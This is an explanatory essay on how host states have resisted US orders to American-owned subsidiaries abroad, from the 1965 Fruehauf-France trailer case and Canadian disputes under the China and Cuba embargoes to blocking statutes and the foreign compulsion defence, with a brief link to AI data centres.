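# When host states override US orders to American companies on their soil: from Fruehauf and the Siberian pipeline to AI data centres abroad

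## How a US order reaches a company abroad, and how the host state can answer

American companies do much of their business abroad through local subsidiaries, which can receive orders from two governments. The United States, as the parent company's home state, has at various times told subsidiaries to stop selling to China, Cuba or the Soviet Union. The host state, where the subsidiary operates, has sometimes told them to continue. Most of the well-known clashes grew out of Cold War embargoes. They matter again because American firms now run AI data centres in many countries, and Washington may one day order one of these firms to cut off a customer that the host state wants served.

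In 1997, Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary, a separate company under Canadian law, faced conflicting orders over clothing from Cuba that it was selling. The trade lawyer Harry Clark reports in his 1999 survey, *Dealing with U.S. Extraterritorial Sanctions and Foreign Countermeasures*, that US authorities demanded an end to the sales, while Canadian authorities insisted that they continue and threatened fines of up to C$1.5 million. The company removed the clothing from its shelves, then restocked it within two weeks, apparently because it judged the Canadian legal risk to be greater. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2005), the American parent then announced publicly that its subsidiary had defied its instructions, and both governments let the matter drop. No court ever ruled on which order should have prevailed.

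### Territory and nationality

A state needs what Transnational Litigation Blog's *Jurisdiction to Prescribe* calls a "genuine connection" to whatever it wants to regulate, and this limit also applies to sanctions. The two main kinds of connection are territory and nationality. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct on its soil or conduct that has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) relies on the nationality principle when it describes American data centre operators as giving Washington legal reach into other countries. States also invoke a protective principle, which covers foreign conduct that threatens their security, but its scope is much disputed.

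If a French subsidiary of an American group owns a factory in Lyon, France can claim jurisdiction by both territory and nationality, since customary international law, as Clark notes, ordinarily treats a company as a national of the state under whose law it was formed. The United States can base its claim only on who owns the shares. This was the European Community's main complaint in its *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982), which answered an American ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The Community argued that territory and nationality were the two generally accepted grounds for jurisdiction, and that the ban met neither when it governed what non-American companies did outside the United States with their own property and technical data.

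A branch is a foreign office or site of the parent company and, unlike a subsidiary, has no separate legal existence. An American company's Paris branch is therefore legally the American company itself, and the United States can claim jurisdiction over it by nationality without any argument about shareholdings. France can still claim jurisdiction because the branch is on its territory, and the two states' orders may conflict, but the US claim is much stronger than it would be over a subsidiary.

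American rules have reflected this difference. When Clark wrote, the embargoes on Iran, Iraq, Libya and Sudan generally bound only "U.S. persons", which excluded every company formed under foreign law. The embargoes on Cuba and North Korea also bound foreign subsidiaries, and drew the loudest protests.

Congress has the authority to make a rule for the factory in Lyon, but no American official may enforce it there by entering the building, seizing the stock or arresting the manager unless France agrees. France, by contrast, has police and bailiffs nearby. Richardson and colleagues make the same point about data centres. They argue that whether a legal claim gives a state control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. An extraterritorial order, one that a state applies to conduct outside its territory, therefore has to work through something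 the state can reach at home.

### Three routes for a US order

Three groups of statutes supply most of the orders:

- The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 lets the president prohibit dealings in which a designated foreign country has an interest. It originally covered wartime, later also declared emergencies, and it is the basis of the Cuban embargo.
- The export control acts, a series that runs from 1949 to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, let the government license or forbid the export of American goods and technology, and their re-export from one foreign country to another.
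- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president broad powers over foreign transactions after a declaration of emergency. It also kept the export regulations alive when the export statute of the day expired in 1994.

A US order attracts the least attention when it goes through the parent company. James Corcoran's 1968 paper *The Trading with the Enemy Act and the Controlled Canadian Corporation* describes how this worked under the embargo on China. The Treasury Department warned the American shareholders that they would face penalties if the Canadian subsidiary went ahead with a sale. The parent had to apply for any licence, so no Canadian company ever appeared as a petitioner in Washington, and the United States avoided an open challenge to Canadian sovereignty.

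Corcoran thought the legal basis weak. The Act punished "wilful" violations, and a parent does not obviously break a rule wilfully just by owning shares in a company that breaks it. But he knew of no case that had tested the point. Fear of bad publicity or lost government contracts was enough to make parents comply. A parent is more exposed if it takes part in the deal. Clark mentions that some Washington regulators think a parent is not even allowed to tell its subsidiary that it is all right to proceed. The US continued to use the method after the China embargo ended. JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes, describes a case in which the Treasury pursued American Honda over 13 alleged violations of the Cuba rules between 2011 and 2014, although a Canadian finance subsidiary had carried out the dealings entirely on its own.

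The US can also put pressure on a company through its American directors and managers, since US rules bind American citizens wherever they live. Corcoran found no prosecutions of directors, and he thought shareholders or a host-state law could easily counter this pressure by putting non-Americans in the majority on the board. Clark advised companies in serious danger of a conflict to have no Americans among the subsidiary's directors, officers and staff.

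Washington can also regulate the subsidiary directly. The Treasury's regulations on China, and later those on Cuba, applied to any "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", defined to include any company, "wherever organized or doing business", that Americans "owned or controlled". Under those terms, Clark observes, a Spanish bank owned by Americans could not guarantee a loan to a Cuban firm. The regulations did not define control; Corcoran thought the most reasonable reading was a simple majority of the voting stock. In the late 1990s, companies could be fined up to $1 million. But a US court can try only companies under its jurisdiction, which may not include a subsidiary with no presence in the United States. This is largely why the Treasury preferred to put pressure on parent companies.

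US re-export rules apply to American products wherever they are and whoever holds them, so they bind even companies with no American owner. A Spanish company, for example, may not send American bottling equipment on to Cuba. The embargo rules that Clark surveyed also covered foreign products if American parts made up more than ten per cent of their value. US rules cover some products made abroad with controlled American technology, even if they contain nothing American. The Commerce Department has greatly widened this category since 2020, above all for chips and for sales to companies on its blacklists. Clark regarded the American origin of the goods as the only apparent argument that such controls comply with international law.

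The Commerce Department enforces these rules with denial orders, which cut a named company off from American goods and technology. It can issue one against a foreign company that no US court could try, because the order takes effect through the company's suppliers, who must stop shipping to it. A plant that runs on American components can therefore lose its business without any American official entering the host state.

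### What the host state can do

The host's possible answers, from the mildest to the most forceful, are these:

1. Protest. The European Community sent Washington notes in July and August 1982 that called the pipeline rules contrary to international law. A protest puts no duty on the company, which remains free to obey the United States.
2. A blocking statute, a law that forbids companies in the host state to comply with named foreign laws or shields them from the effects.
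3. A court order. A customer or a minority shareholder asks a local court to hold the company to its contract, and the court can punish disobedience.
4. Requisition. The government itself compels the company to supply the goods or services, or takes over their use, in the national interest. France used this power in the pipeline dispute.
5. Taking over management. A court or a ministry replaces the people who would have obeyed Washington, as when a French court put an administrator in charge of Fruehauf-France in 1965 so that an order bound for China could go ahead.
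6. Taking ownership. Cuba did this to American property on a grand scale after its revolution. A US commission has certified 5,913 claims worth nearly $2 billion before interest, according to HillNotes' *The Impact of the Helms-Burton Act on Canadian Companies Operating in Cuba* (2020), a briefing from Canada's parliamentary library.

A state need not climb these steps in order, and one measure can combine two of them, as the Fruehauf ruling did.

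Blocking statutes are the most common legal answer. Britain passed one in 1980 and Canada in 1984; Mexico and the European Union followed in 1996, after the US Congress tightened the Cuban embargo. According to The Foreign Service Journal, their drafters borrowed partly from US laws against taking part in the Arab League's boycott of Israel. Besides banning compliance, such a law usually bars local courts from enforcing judgments under the foreign statute, and it often lets a company sue to recover what such a judgment has cost it. Canada's order on Cuba also covers informal pressure passed through a parent company. Since 1996 it has forbidden Canadian companies and their managers to follow even an "intimation of policy" about the embargo from someone in a position to influence the company, and it requires them to report any such message to the attorney general. The Canadian law firm Miller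 Thomson still warns clients about the conflict in its note *The Canada-U.S.-Cuba compliance catch-22*.

These laws are weak because they forbid a motive. A Canadian company may decline to trade with Cuba because margins are poor or customers pay late, but not because the US government told it to. Canada's order also covers decisions in which the embargo was only one reason among several, but a prosecutor still has to prove the managers' motives. Clark advised subsidiaries that avoided sanctioned countries to record their business reasons when they made the decision, in case they were questioned later. A court order or requisition is much harder to evade this way because it names an act, such as delivering certain machines by a certain date, and anyone can see whether the company has done it.

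### The defence of foreign sovereign compulsion

A company that obeys the host state may then have to defend itself in an American court. It can plead foreign sovereign compulsion, meaning that another state's law forced it to break US law. Clark, who followed the 1987 edition of an influential restatement of US foreign relations law, presented this defence as a doctrine of international law that American courts had applied unevenly. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign State Compulsion*, which uses the newer edition, says instead that no general rule of international law requires a state to excuse anyone on this ground, and that the defence depends on whether the particular US statute can be read to allow it.

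Where a statute does leave room for an excuse, the company must show that it faced a real likelihood of a severe penalty under the foreign law, and that it tried in good faith to escape the conflict, for instance by asking the foreign government for permission to comply with US law. In 1958 the Supreme Court excused a Swiss company that had failed to hand over bank records because the Swiss authorities had confiscated them. In 1970 a federal court in Delaware excused an oil company that had refused to deal with a refiner, because Venezuela had specifically ordered the boycott. Informal guidance from a foreign government is not enough.

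A defence based on blocking statutes failed this test in *United States v. Brodie* (2001), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Prosecutors had charged Bro-Tech, a Pennsylvania company that made water-purification resins, along with its two owners and James Sabzali, a Canadian who had managed its sales in Canada, over sales to Cuba through intermediaries. The defendants argued that Canadian, British and EU blocking laws had compelled the trade. The court said that those laws "do not order people or corporations to trade with Cuba". No government had sent these defendants a specific order, and their counsel could not say whether anyone had ever been prosecuted under the blocking laws. The sales had also begun before Canada issued its blocking order, and the judge refused to assume that the defendants' motive had later changed from profit to fear of prosecution.

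Two further points in the ruling matter beyond Cuba. First, prosecutors had not charged the foreign affiliates, which were the companies that Canadian or British law might truly have compelled. They had charged the American parent and its owners, so what Canadian law demanded of the Canadian office was irrelevant. Second, the court noted that nobody had ever applied the defence in a criminal case. It agreed with the government that deference to foreign states had no place in one, since the executive had already weighed the diplomatic consequences when it chose to prosecute. The court barely left open the possibility that due process might protect a defendant who really had no choice.

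Sabzali was convicted in 2002. The Christian Science Monitor's *US to firms trading with Cuba* reports that eight of the 21 charges on which he was convicted concerned the years when he lived in Canada, where the trade was legal. In the end, he pleaded guilty to a single charge of smuggling and received a year's probation and a $10,000 fine, according to a Canadian Press story reposted by the Canadian Network on Cuba, a campaign group.

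US agencies are about as cautious as the courts. The Justice Department recognises the defence in antitrust cases. The Commerce Department allows a limited exception for local law even in its anti-boycott rules, which exist to counter foreign commands. An agency can also license the forbidden act to avoid a diplomatic quarrel, but Clark warned that applying for a licence might itself expose the subsidiary to liability under the host's blocking statute.

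Under the reasoning in *Brodie*, a company has a stronger excuse for disobeying a US order when the host state responds more forcefully. A requisition addressed to one company by name, with prison for managers who refuse, supplies the specific command and credible threat that the blocking statutes lacked. It would still do little to excuse a parent in the United States that had encouraged the deal, and the doctrine does not stop Washington from cutting off the subsidiary's supplies.

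## Fruehauf-France, 1965: a French court puts an administrator in charge

Fruehauf-France, an American-owned maker of truck trailers, received a specific command of this kind in 1965. A French court took control of the company from its directors and appointed an administrator to finish an order bound for China. People inside the company, not the French government, had asked the court to step in.

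### The order and the instruction to cancel

The Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned two-thirds of Fruehauf-France, and French investors owned the rest, according to Corcoran. Fruehauf-France's president and general manager, Raoul Massardy, was a Frenchman who had bought and resold the trailers that the American army left in Europe after the Second World War. According to a company history from Wielton Group, a Polish trailer maker, this trade grew into an assembly plant in 1946, in cooperation with the American firm, and a modern factory at Auxerre in 1958.

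The customer, Automobiles Berliet, was a French truck maker with high hopes for its business in China. According to China Car History's *The amazing story of Paul Berliet and China*, Berliet had been selling trucks there since 1958 through its plants in North Africa. France exchanged ambassadors with the People's Republic in 1964, and President de Gaulle encouraged French businessmen to trade with it. In 1965 Berliet showed trucks at a French exhibition in Beijing, which led to a licensing contract worth 41 million francs. That contract was separate from the trailer order, but it suggests how much Berliet stood to lose if it became known in Beijing as an unreliable supplier.

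The United States was the only major Western industrial country that banned all trade with China. Its allies withheld only the strategic goods on an agreed list. Selling ordinary trailers to China could therefore be legal in France and a crime under American rules.

Berliet ordered 60 trailers from Fruehauf-France for export to China. US authorities then began to investigate the sale as a possible breach of the Trading with the Enemy Act, according to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a case summary for law students. Corcoran writes that the Treasury "apparently" notified the parent company, which was its usual method. On paper, a wilful violation carried up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $10,000. Fruehauf-International, which oversaw the group's foreign companies, directed Fruehauf-France to cancel the contract.

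Fruehauf-France first asked Berliet to cancel the contract voluntarily, but Berliet refused and threatened to sue. Several key people at Fruehauf-France resigned, eventually including Massardy. The French directors and officers, who were outnumbered by the Americans, sued the American directors and shareholders in the local commercial court. Corcoran describes the plaintiffs as minority shareholders. They may well have been both directors and shareholders, since directors of French companies had to own some of the shares (Torem and Craig, *Control of Foreign Investment in France*, 1968).

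The court appointed a temporary administrator with instructions to complete the contract. The Detroit parent appealed, and on 22 May 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment.

### Why the company's interest came before the majority's

The American directors argued that a commercial court had no jurisdiction to interfere in a company's management just to uphold the position of its minority. This was a serious argument, because people who own two-thirds of a company normally decide what it sells and to whom. If a court overruled them whenever the minority disagreed, it would soon be managing many companies.

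The commercial court doubted that Fruehauf-France could stay in business if it cancelled the contract. It found that Berliet accounted for 40 per cent of the company's export business, and that breaking the contract would expose the company to damages of more than five million francs, or roughly $1 million at the exchange rate that Torem and Craig use. It also found that more than 600 French employees would lose their jobs if the company collapsed.

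The damages are the firmest of these three figures, because they would follow directly from the breach and Berliet had already threatened to sue. The 40 per cent is a share of exports, presumably because Berliet shipped the trailers abroad, and does not show how much of the company's total sales depended on Berliet. The 600 jobs were at risk only if the company failed, which was a forecast.

The most important legal step was the appeal court's ruling that a judge appointing an administrator should put the company's interest before the personal interests of its shareholders, even those in the majority. In most disputes this principle makes no difference, because the majority has the most money at stake and its wishes are therefore a fair guide to what is good for the company.

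The parent company's reason for cancelling lay outside Fruehauf-France. Cancellation would protect the parent from trouble with the US government, while Fruehauf-France would pay Berliet's damages and lose its custom. If the damages came to five million francs, the French shareholders would in effect bear about 1.7 million through their third of the company and get nothing in return. The American shareholders would bear the rest, but they might accept that loss to avoid prosecution or losing government contracts in the United States. A judge could conclude that the majority was using its votes for its own purposes and harming the company, without finding that American directors are any less entitled than French ones to run a French company.

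According to Corcoran, the court also considered more than the shareholders' financial interests, citing public policy considerations that included employment. On this view, the company's interest was wider than the combined interests of its shareholders. French concern about American control thus became part of a dispute over company management, although no French law on trade with China required anyone to deliver the trailers.

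It also mattered that Fruehauf-France had already accepted the order. If the parent had told it in advance to refuse all Chinese business, there would have been no broken contract or claim for damages, and the French directors could only have argued that the company was missing an opportunity. Courts are much less likely to replace a board over that. The ruling therefore allowed the French minority to rescue a signed contract, but it did not clearly allow them to make the company seek new orders from China.

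### Why the court did not need to rule on US law

The court had to decide whether a French company with a contract to supply another French company needed a temporary administrator to protect it from its majority owner. The American Society of International Law published the judgment in English as *French Court Decision on Jurisdiction Over Subsidiaries of Foreign Companies* (1966), a title that suggests a broader ruling on whether Washington or Paris had authority over the subsidiary.

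For that purpose, the US embargo mattered only as an explanation for the majority's conduct. The French company needed an administrator whether or not the embargo was valid in the United States. The court therefore did not have to decide whether international law allowed the United States to regulate a company because Americans owned its shares, or whether the Treasury could punish a parent for its subsidiary's sales.

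The damages figure depended on the assumption that a French court would not accept the US Treasury's prohibition as an excuse for failing to deliver. Otherwise, Berliet could not have recovered five million francs, and much of the danger to Fruehauf-France would have disappeared. In that limited respect, the court refused to give the embargo any effect in France, though it did not rule on whether the embargo was lawful.

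This approach helped everyone except the parent. The judges avoided finding that the United States had broken international law, a ruling that would have been hard for Washington to ignore. Their remedy also didn't need American cooperation, because the administrator could carry out the contract in France whatever Fruehauf's executives in Detroit decided. An order to the parent to withdraw its instruction would have forced those executives to defy either a French judge or the US Treasury.

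### A private lawsuit, not a requisition

In the Fruehauf case, private plaintiffs went to court, and a judge put an administrator in charge of the company to protect it. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, by contrast, the command came from the government itself. Some accounts of the Fruehauf case wrongly say that France requisitioned the trailers or the company. Nor did France become the customer. The American parent kept its shares, though for a time it could not use them to direct the business.

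A government can order a requisition without waiting for a plaintiff, but a court needs someone with a recognised interest to bring a case, and evidence that the company is in danger. The French shareholders had that interest because they owned a third of the company, and Massardy and his colleagues knew about the order and the instruction to cancel it. Without them, the contract might have been dropped quietly, as Chinese orders to American-owned companies in Canada often were.

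A wholly owned subsidiary is much harder to protect in this way. Torem and Craig point out that no parent could literally own every share of a French company, because the law required at least seven shareholders. But the other shareholders in a "wholly owned" subsidiary would typically hold a few shares each to satisfy the rule, and they would have little reason to sue the parent that had put them there. The customer could still sue for breach of contract, but a claim for damages would not necessarily get the goods delivered.

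A court-appointed administrator is nonetheless a powerful tool once in place. Pressure on a parent company works only if the subsidiary's managers obey the parent. The parent could still tell Fruehauf-France to cancel the sale, but the person now in charge answered to the French court. A Dutch court's suspension of the chip maker Nexperia's chief executive in 2025 invites comparison with Fruehauf for the same reason, though that case did not begin with a US order to stop one sale.

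The administrator's authority over the company was useful only if the company had what it needed to do the work. He could tell French workers to build trailers in a French factory. But if finishing the trailers had required a part that only the parent company in Detroit could supply, the parent could have withheld it, and a French court could have done little to force a shipment from the United States. Neither Corcoran nor Quimbee mentions any such dependence.

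### What happened to the trailers and the parent

The trailers probably went to Berliet, since the administrator's instructions were to complete the contract. Corcoran writes as if the sale had gone ahead, and says that the French company "clearly engaged in a prohibited transaction". But that remark does not prove that 60 trailers reached China, because the American regulations prohibited dealings in any property in which China had a direct or indirect interest. Fruehauf-France might have broken them well before it shipped anything.

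Corcoran also found no evidence that anyone in the United States had tried to prosecute the parent, its officers or its shareholders, and gives no reason for the Treasury's inaction. A common and plausible explanation is that the Treasury excused the parent because it had lost control of the subsidiary, but this does not fit the regulations very well. They covered foreign companies that Americans "owned or controlled", and the Detroit company still owned two-thirds of Fruehauf-France's shares after the administrator took control. On the plain wording, Fruehauf-France remained subject to the embargo throughout.

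Loss of control is more persuasive as an answer to the charge that the parent acted wilfully. The group had directed Fruehauf-France to cancel the contract, and the parent appealed after the commercial court intervened. A prosecutor would have found it very hard to show that the sale was the parent's deliberate act. The Treasury also had good reason not to test this in court, since losing would have weakened its warnings to other parent companies.

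Some accounts say the French government sent diplomatic notes to Washington about the case. The notes remain unpublished, so it is unknown whether France threatened any consequences or whether the notes influenced the Treasury's decision. A wish to avoid a quarrel with France could explain the lack of a prosecution just as well as Fruehauf's loss of control over its French subsidiary could.

The outcome shows at most that an American parent escaped punishment after it had opposed the sale and a foreign court had overruled it. The Treasury's inaction was not a legal ruling, and another company could not safely rely on it, especially if that company had quietly welcomed a court's intervention. The United States also maintained its claim to authority over foreign subsidiaries. Corcoran observes in a follow-up article, *The Trading with the Enemy Act*, that even when the United States relaxed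 the China rules in December 1969, it licensed certain sales by these companies without conceding that it had no right to forbid them.

The parent's loss of control was temporary. Fruehauf Corporation still owned European companies more than twenty years after the lawsuit. In 1988 the British trade magazine Commercial Motor reported that it was selling 60 per cent of its equity in them for about £56 million and would keep the other 40 per cent in a merged group. The dispute did not ruin the French operation either. The Auxerre factory employed 2,000 people in 1975, according to Wielton Group's history.

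### Did the case change how France screened foreign investment?

France tightened some of its controls on foreign investors less than two years after the judgment, and the Fruehauf case is sometimes given as a reason. But the government already had controls before 1965. Since 1939, exchange controls had required official permission for most dealings in foreign currency. By the 1960s, foreigners needed the finance ministry's authorisation to form a commercial company in France or to invest in an unlisted one.

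A law of December 1966 abolished this system and declared that financial relations between France and other countries were free. It let the government reintroduce controls by decree, and the government did so within a month. Under the decree of January 1967, a foreign investor had to notify the finance ministry before making a direct investment. This broadly meant an investment that gave the investor control of a French business, increased its existing control or expanded a company it already controlled. The ministry had two months to ask for a postponement, which could become permanent. If it did nothing, the investment could go ahead. Violations could bring one to three months in prison and a fine of up to twice the sum involved.

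This was milder than the old system in one respect, because the ministry now had to act if it wanted to stop an investment. But it was stricter in others. Opening a branch always required notification, even if no investment came from abroad. So did the sale of a French subsidiary by one American company to another, which the old rules had not covered because no foreign currency entered or left France.

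The new rules could also affect the balance between a foreign majority and a French minority. Torem and Craig give the example of a majority shareholder that lends money to its French subsidiary. If the loan increased the lender's control, the ministry could require notification and object. This might matter in a company like Fruehauf-France, where the minority's stake had given it a reason to go to court and the ability to be heard there.

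It is much less clear that the Fruehauf case caused the change. Torem and Craig describe a wider French fear of foreign takeovers in important industries, particularly technically advanced ones, where foreign ownership might leave France dependent on research done elsewhere. The value of American direct investment in France rose from $640 million in 1959 to about $1.76 billion in 1966. Michel Debré, the finance minister, defended continued control by arguing that the French and European idea of freedom in this area "must be more restricted than the American conception". These concerns would have existed without the Fruehauf dispute. The case probably strengthened them by showing that an American parent could pass on Washington's foreign policy along with its own commercial decisions, but the timing alone does not show that it led to the decree.

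The decree also treated French companies under foreign control as foreign investors for the purpose of screening investments. France therefore did not always rely on the rule that a company's nationality depends on where it was formed. During the First World War, French courts had also looked beyond a company's formal nationality and asked whether enemy subjects held most of its capital or managed it. Both France and the United States considered who controlled a company, but France did so to regulate investment in its own territory, while the US Treasury did so to stop a French factory from selling to a French customer.

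Screening may not protect against American orders, because it applies when an investor buys or expands a business, and the order may arrive years later. But a government can use the approval process to ask for changes in an investment. Corcoran thought Canada might learn from Fruehauf by requiring, in certain cases, that local shareholders hold a significant minority of an American-controlled company. They could then watch the company and go to court if the parent tried to cancel a lawful sale.

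He saw two practical problems with this idea. Minority shareholders might not know what orders the company had received, or care enough to find out. And an American parent that had learned from the Fruehauf case could organise its business so that foreign orders never reached the subsidiary, leaving it without the kind of signed contract that had allowed Massardy and his colleagues to fight over the Chinese trailers.

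## American subsidiaries in Canada and Latin America: the China and Cuba embargoes

By the mid-1950s, some American groups were already keeping Chinese orders away from their Canadian subsidiaries. In 1956 a trading company offered to represent Canadian manufacturers in China. Canadian Sandpapers replied that it could not ship anything there because it was affiliated with an American firm. Dominion Rubber and Canadian Johns-Manville forwarded the letter to the New York offices that handled their groups' exports. Harold Winch, a member of parliament, read these replies to the House of Commons in 1959, and Corcoran reprints them in his 1968 study.

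The Canadian government seems to have known almost nothing about this. The American regulations dated from December 1950, but in July 1958 Lester Pearson, whose party had governed until June 1957, had to ask in parliament when Washington had passed the law behind them. He also insisted that nobody had used it against a Canadian exporter while his party was in power. Corcoran takes this ignorance as a sign that the Treasury's method of warning only the American parent companies had worked well.

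### Ford's 1,000 vehicles and other lost sales

In the first case to become public, in early 1958, Ford reportedly refused to let its Canadian subsidiary even consider selling 1,000 vehicles to China, because the US Treasury had ruled that its regulations applied. Canada traded freely with China in non-strategic goods, and a government-sponsored trade mission had just returned from China. Exports made up about 20 per cent of Canada's gross national product, against about 5 per cent in the United States. The news caused an uproar in parliament.

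It is uncertain whether Ford of Canada lost a real order. The trade minister, Gordon Churchill, told the Commons in June 1958 that he had no direct proof that anyone had placed the order or that another government had caused its cancellation. Corcoran concedes that some of the Chinese approaches may have been only inquiries, meant to stir up trouble between Canada and the United States.

The Aluminium Company of Canada, known as Alcan, turned down a million-dollar Chinese order in 1958, when Canada was in recession and aluminium workers were losing their jobs. Americans owned most of Alcan's shares, but these were spread among thousands of investors, so the Treasury had no parent company to threaten. In 1960 the American legal scholar Kingman Brewster discussed a hypothetical company like Alcan. He thought that US law probably did not apply to it, but that its easiest course was still to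 "find some pretext for turning down the order". According to Corcoran, Alcan was afraid of harming its sales in the United States.

Other companies refused for reasons that are hard to check. Massey-Ferguson declined to supply 400 tractors in 1961, supposedly because it lacked the factory capacity in Canada. Between 1963 and 1965, American-controlled manufacturers would not supply Canadian exporters with car parts for China and gave no reason.

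Nobody knows how many sales Canada lost, because the only known cases are those that leaked. Some companies might also have stayed out of China for reasons unrelated to the embargo. Corcoran cites a survey of 227 American-controlled firms in Canada, of which 75 had no export sales organisation and another 40 exported only through their parent companies. An order to one of those 40 would have reached American managers first, whichever country it came from. The sums were probably small, and Canadians were as angry about American control over the decisions as about the lost money.

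Some parent companies went further than the law required. In 1964 American-owned makers of heavy machinery refused to let their Canadian products go to a trade fair in Moscow, although the Trading with the Enemy Act did not cover the Soviet Union. In 1965 American-controlled mills in Canada refused to grind wheat that the Soviet Union had bought for Cuba, though no US regulation forbade them to.

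### Consultation between Ottawa and Washington

Canada responded through diplomacy, and Prime Minister John Diefenbaker raised the Ford case when President Eisenhower visited Ottawa in July 1958. Diefenbaker reported afterwards that if refusing an order might affect Canadian economic activity, Washington would "consider favorably" exempting the American parent from the regulations. A subsidiary with a Chinese order would tell its parent, which could apply for a licence. The subsidiary would also tell the Canadian government, which would raise the case with Washington if the order was genuine, posed no security risk and mattered to the economy.

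The United States granted licences under this arrangement. One let Rayonier's Canadian subsidiary sell wood pulp to China, and another let Fairbanks-Morse recondition used railway engines owned by Canada's state railway. Neither sale went through, and Corcoran reports no completed sale to China under a licence.

The arrangement could help only a company that wanted to sell, because a parent that preferred to avoid trouble could choose not to apply. In January 1959, six months after the agreement, a member of parliament reported that B. F. Goodrich of Ohio had stopped its Canadian subsidiary from selling rubber belting to China. When the exporters who could not buy car parts asked the Canadian government for help, it refused to intervene between suppliers and their customers.

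Members of parliament proposed several laws on foreign ownership in these years, but none dealt directly with the embargo. Corcoran could not see how to draft one, because a company could have many commercial reasons for refusing a purchase order. Courts also usually had no signed contract to enforce, unlike in the Fruehauf case, because the parent had made sure the subsidiary never accepted the order.

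### The licence of December 1969

On 24 December 1969 the Treasury gave foreign subsidiaries general permission to trade with China. As Corcoran explains in his second study, finished in 1971, newspapers treated this as a free hand, but the permission had large exceptions. It did not cover:

- goods of American origin, unless the Commerce Department licensed their export;
- strategic goods, wherever they were made, on a list close to the one that America's allies already followed;
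- payments through US dollar accounts, or dealings in other property under US jurisdiction;
- most technical data, such as blueprints;
- most direct shipments to or from China on the company's own vessels, and fuel for any ship;
- anything to do with North Korea or North Vietnam.

The exception for American goods could have undone much of the reform in Canada, because the Treasury did not say how much American content made a product American. A 1965 trade agreement let carmakers move parts freely across the border, and probably every car that American-owned companies built in Canada contained some parts from the United States. So a second order for 1,000 Fords might still have needed a licence from Washington. Corcoran thought the omission looked deliberate, because the same regulations included about ten pages defining Chinese, North Korean and North Vietnamese goods.

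The Treasury still claimed authority over the subsidiaries it had licensed. Read literally, the new text went beyond the old claim, because it "authorised" business with China by every company in most of the non-communist world, including companies with no American owners, which had never needed American permission to trade in their own goods. Corcoran attributed this to odd drafting.

The reform probably owed more to President Nixon's effort to improve relations with Beijing than to Canadian complaints, and Corcoran describes Canada as an incidental beneficiary. The next steps fit that explanation. In May 1971, soon after an American table tennis team visited China, the Treasury lifted the ban on dollar payments, and in June the United States let its own companies sell China a long list of non-strategic American goods.

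### Cars and locomotives for Cuba, 1974

Canadian pressure had more influence on the Cuban embargo. When the United States stopped most exports to Cuba in October 1960, it exempted foreign subsidiaries. In the fuller regulations of July 1963, it claimed authority over them but gave them a general licence to trade with Cuba, provided they used no American goods, finance or ships. Corcoran attributes this restraint largely to Canadian discontent over China.

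In practice the Treasury undid much of the licence's effect by threatening to prosecute the Americans on a subsidiary's board, because the licence protected only the subsidiary. It held that being a director of a company that traded with Cuba was grounds for prosecution, even if the director had opposed the sale. As with the threats to parents, a prosecution for a wilful violation would probably have failed, but few directors would have wanted to risk one. In February 1968 The New York Times reported that a Belgian subsidiary of the American company Sperry Rand had been forced to cancel a $1.2 million order for farm machinery from Cuba.

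In 1974 Argentina and Canada publicly backed sales to Cuba by American subsidiaries. Argentina had given Cuba large credits to buy Argentine goods, and Cuba wanted to spend some of the money on vehicles from the local subsidiaries of Ford, General Motors and Chrysler. The Argentine government maintained that companies formed in Argentina had to follow Argentine trade policy, not American. The US government licensed the sales in April. MLW-Worthington, a Montreal locomotive builder with an American majority owner, also arranged to sell locomotives to Cuba that year. The Canadian government supported the company, and the US government let that sale go ahead too.

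Neither host government had to requisition anything or replace a manager. With the Chinese orders of the 1950s, a parent company could turn down an order before officials in the host state had heard of it. In these later cases, a subsidiary wanted to sell, the customer was known, and the host government had committed itself publicly. If Washington had refused, it would have had to defend the refusal to a friendly government, and the carmakers would have been left to face that government with their factories on its soil.

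In 1975 the Treasury replaced the general licence with a policy of licensing subsidiaries' trade with Cuba "in appropriate cases". According to Clark, a Treasury official quoted in a later study said that the agency granted these licences automatically to anyone who met its criteria, although the new policy sounds stricter. The 1974 disputes were one reason for the change. Another was that the Organization of American States had released its members from their joint embargo on Cuba in July 1975. By 1991 overseas subsidiaries of American companies were doing an estimated $718 million of business with Cuba a year.

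### The Cuban Democracy Act and Canada's order

All of the subsidiaries' trade with Cuba depended on Treasury licences, and Congress could end those licences without claiming any new authority abroad. It did so in the Cuban Democracy Act of 1992, which prohibited the Treasury from licensing such trade unless the contract dated from before 23 October 1992.

Congress passed the law on 5 October. Four days later, before it took effect, Canada's attorney general, Kim Campbell, signed the Government of Canada's *Foreign Extraterritorial Measures (United States) Order, 1992* (1992). The order replaced a similar one from 1990 and forbade Canadian companies to comply with the American rules. Its present wording counts a "denial of authorization" among the American measures that companies must not obey, so a subsidiary cannot excuse itself by pointing to the Treasury's refusal to grant a licence.

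In January 1996 the Canadian government extended the order to services and technology, and to measures by American states and cities as well as the federal government. The amendment also covered dealings with Canadian companies that the United States had blacklisted for doing business in Cuba. The Department of Foreign Affairs and International Trade's *Canada Amends Order Blocking U.S. Trade Restrictions* (1996) told American subsidiaries in Canada that they now had to deal with these companies "on a normal business basis", but the order itself forbids only refusals based on the American blacklist.

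Later that year Parliament also strengthened the statute behind the order, as the European Union adopted its own blocking law. Both were responding to the American Helms-Burton Act, which lets US nationals sue foreign companies for using property that Cuba had confiscated. The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act* (1996) became law on 28 November. It extended the usual protections of a blocking statute to Helms-Burton cases: a bar on enforcing foreign judgments and a right to recover losses.

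This protection was hardly needed for more than twenty years, because successive presidents suspended the right to sue until 2 May 2019. Since then, a Canadian defendant may also sue the American plaintiff to recover its own legal costs while the US case is still running, according to the Department of Justice Canada's fact sheet for businesses, *Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act (FEMA)*. The attorney general must agree first.

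### Wal-Mart's pyjamas

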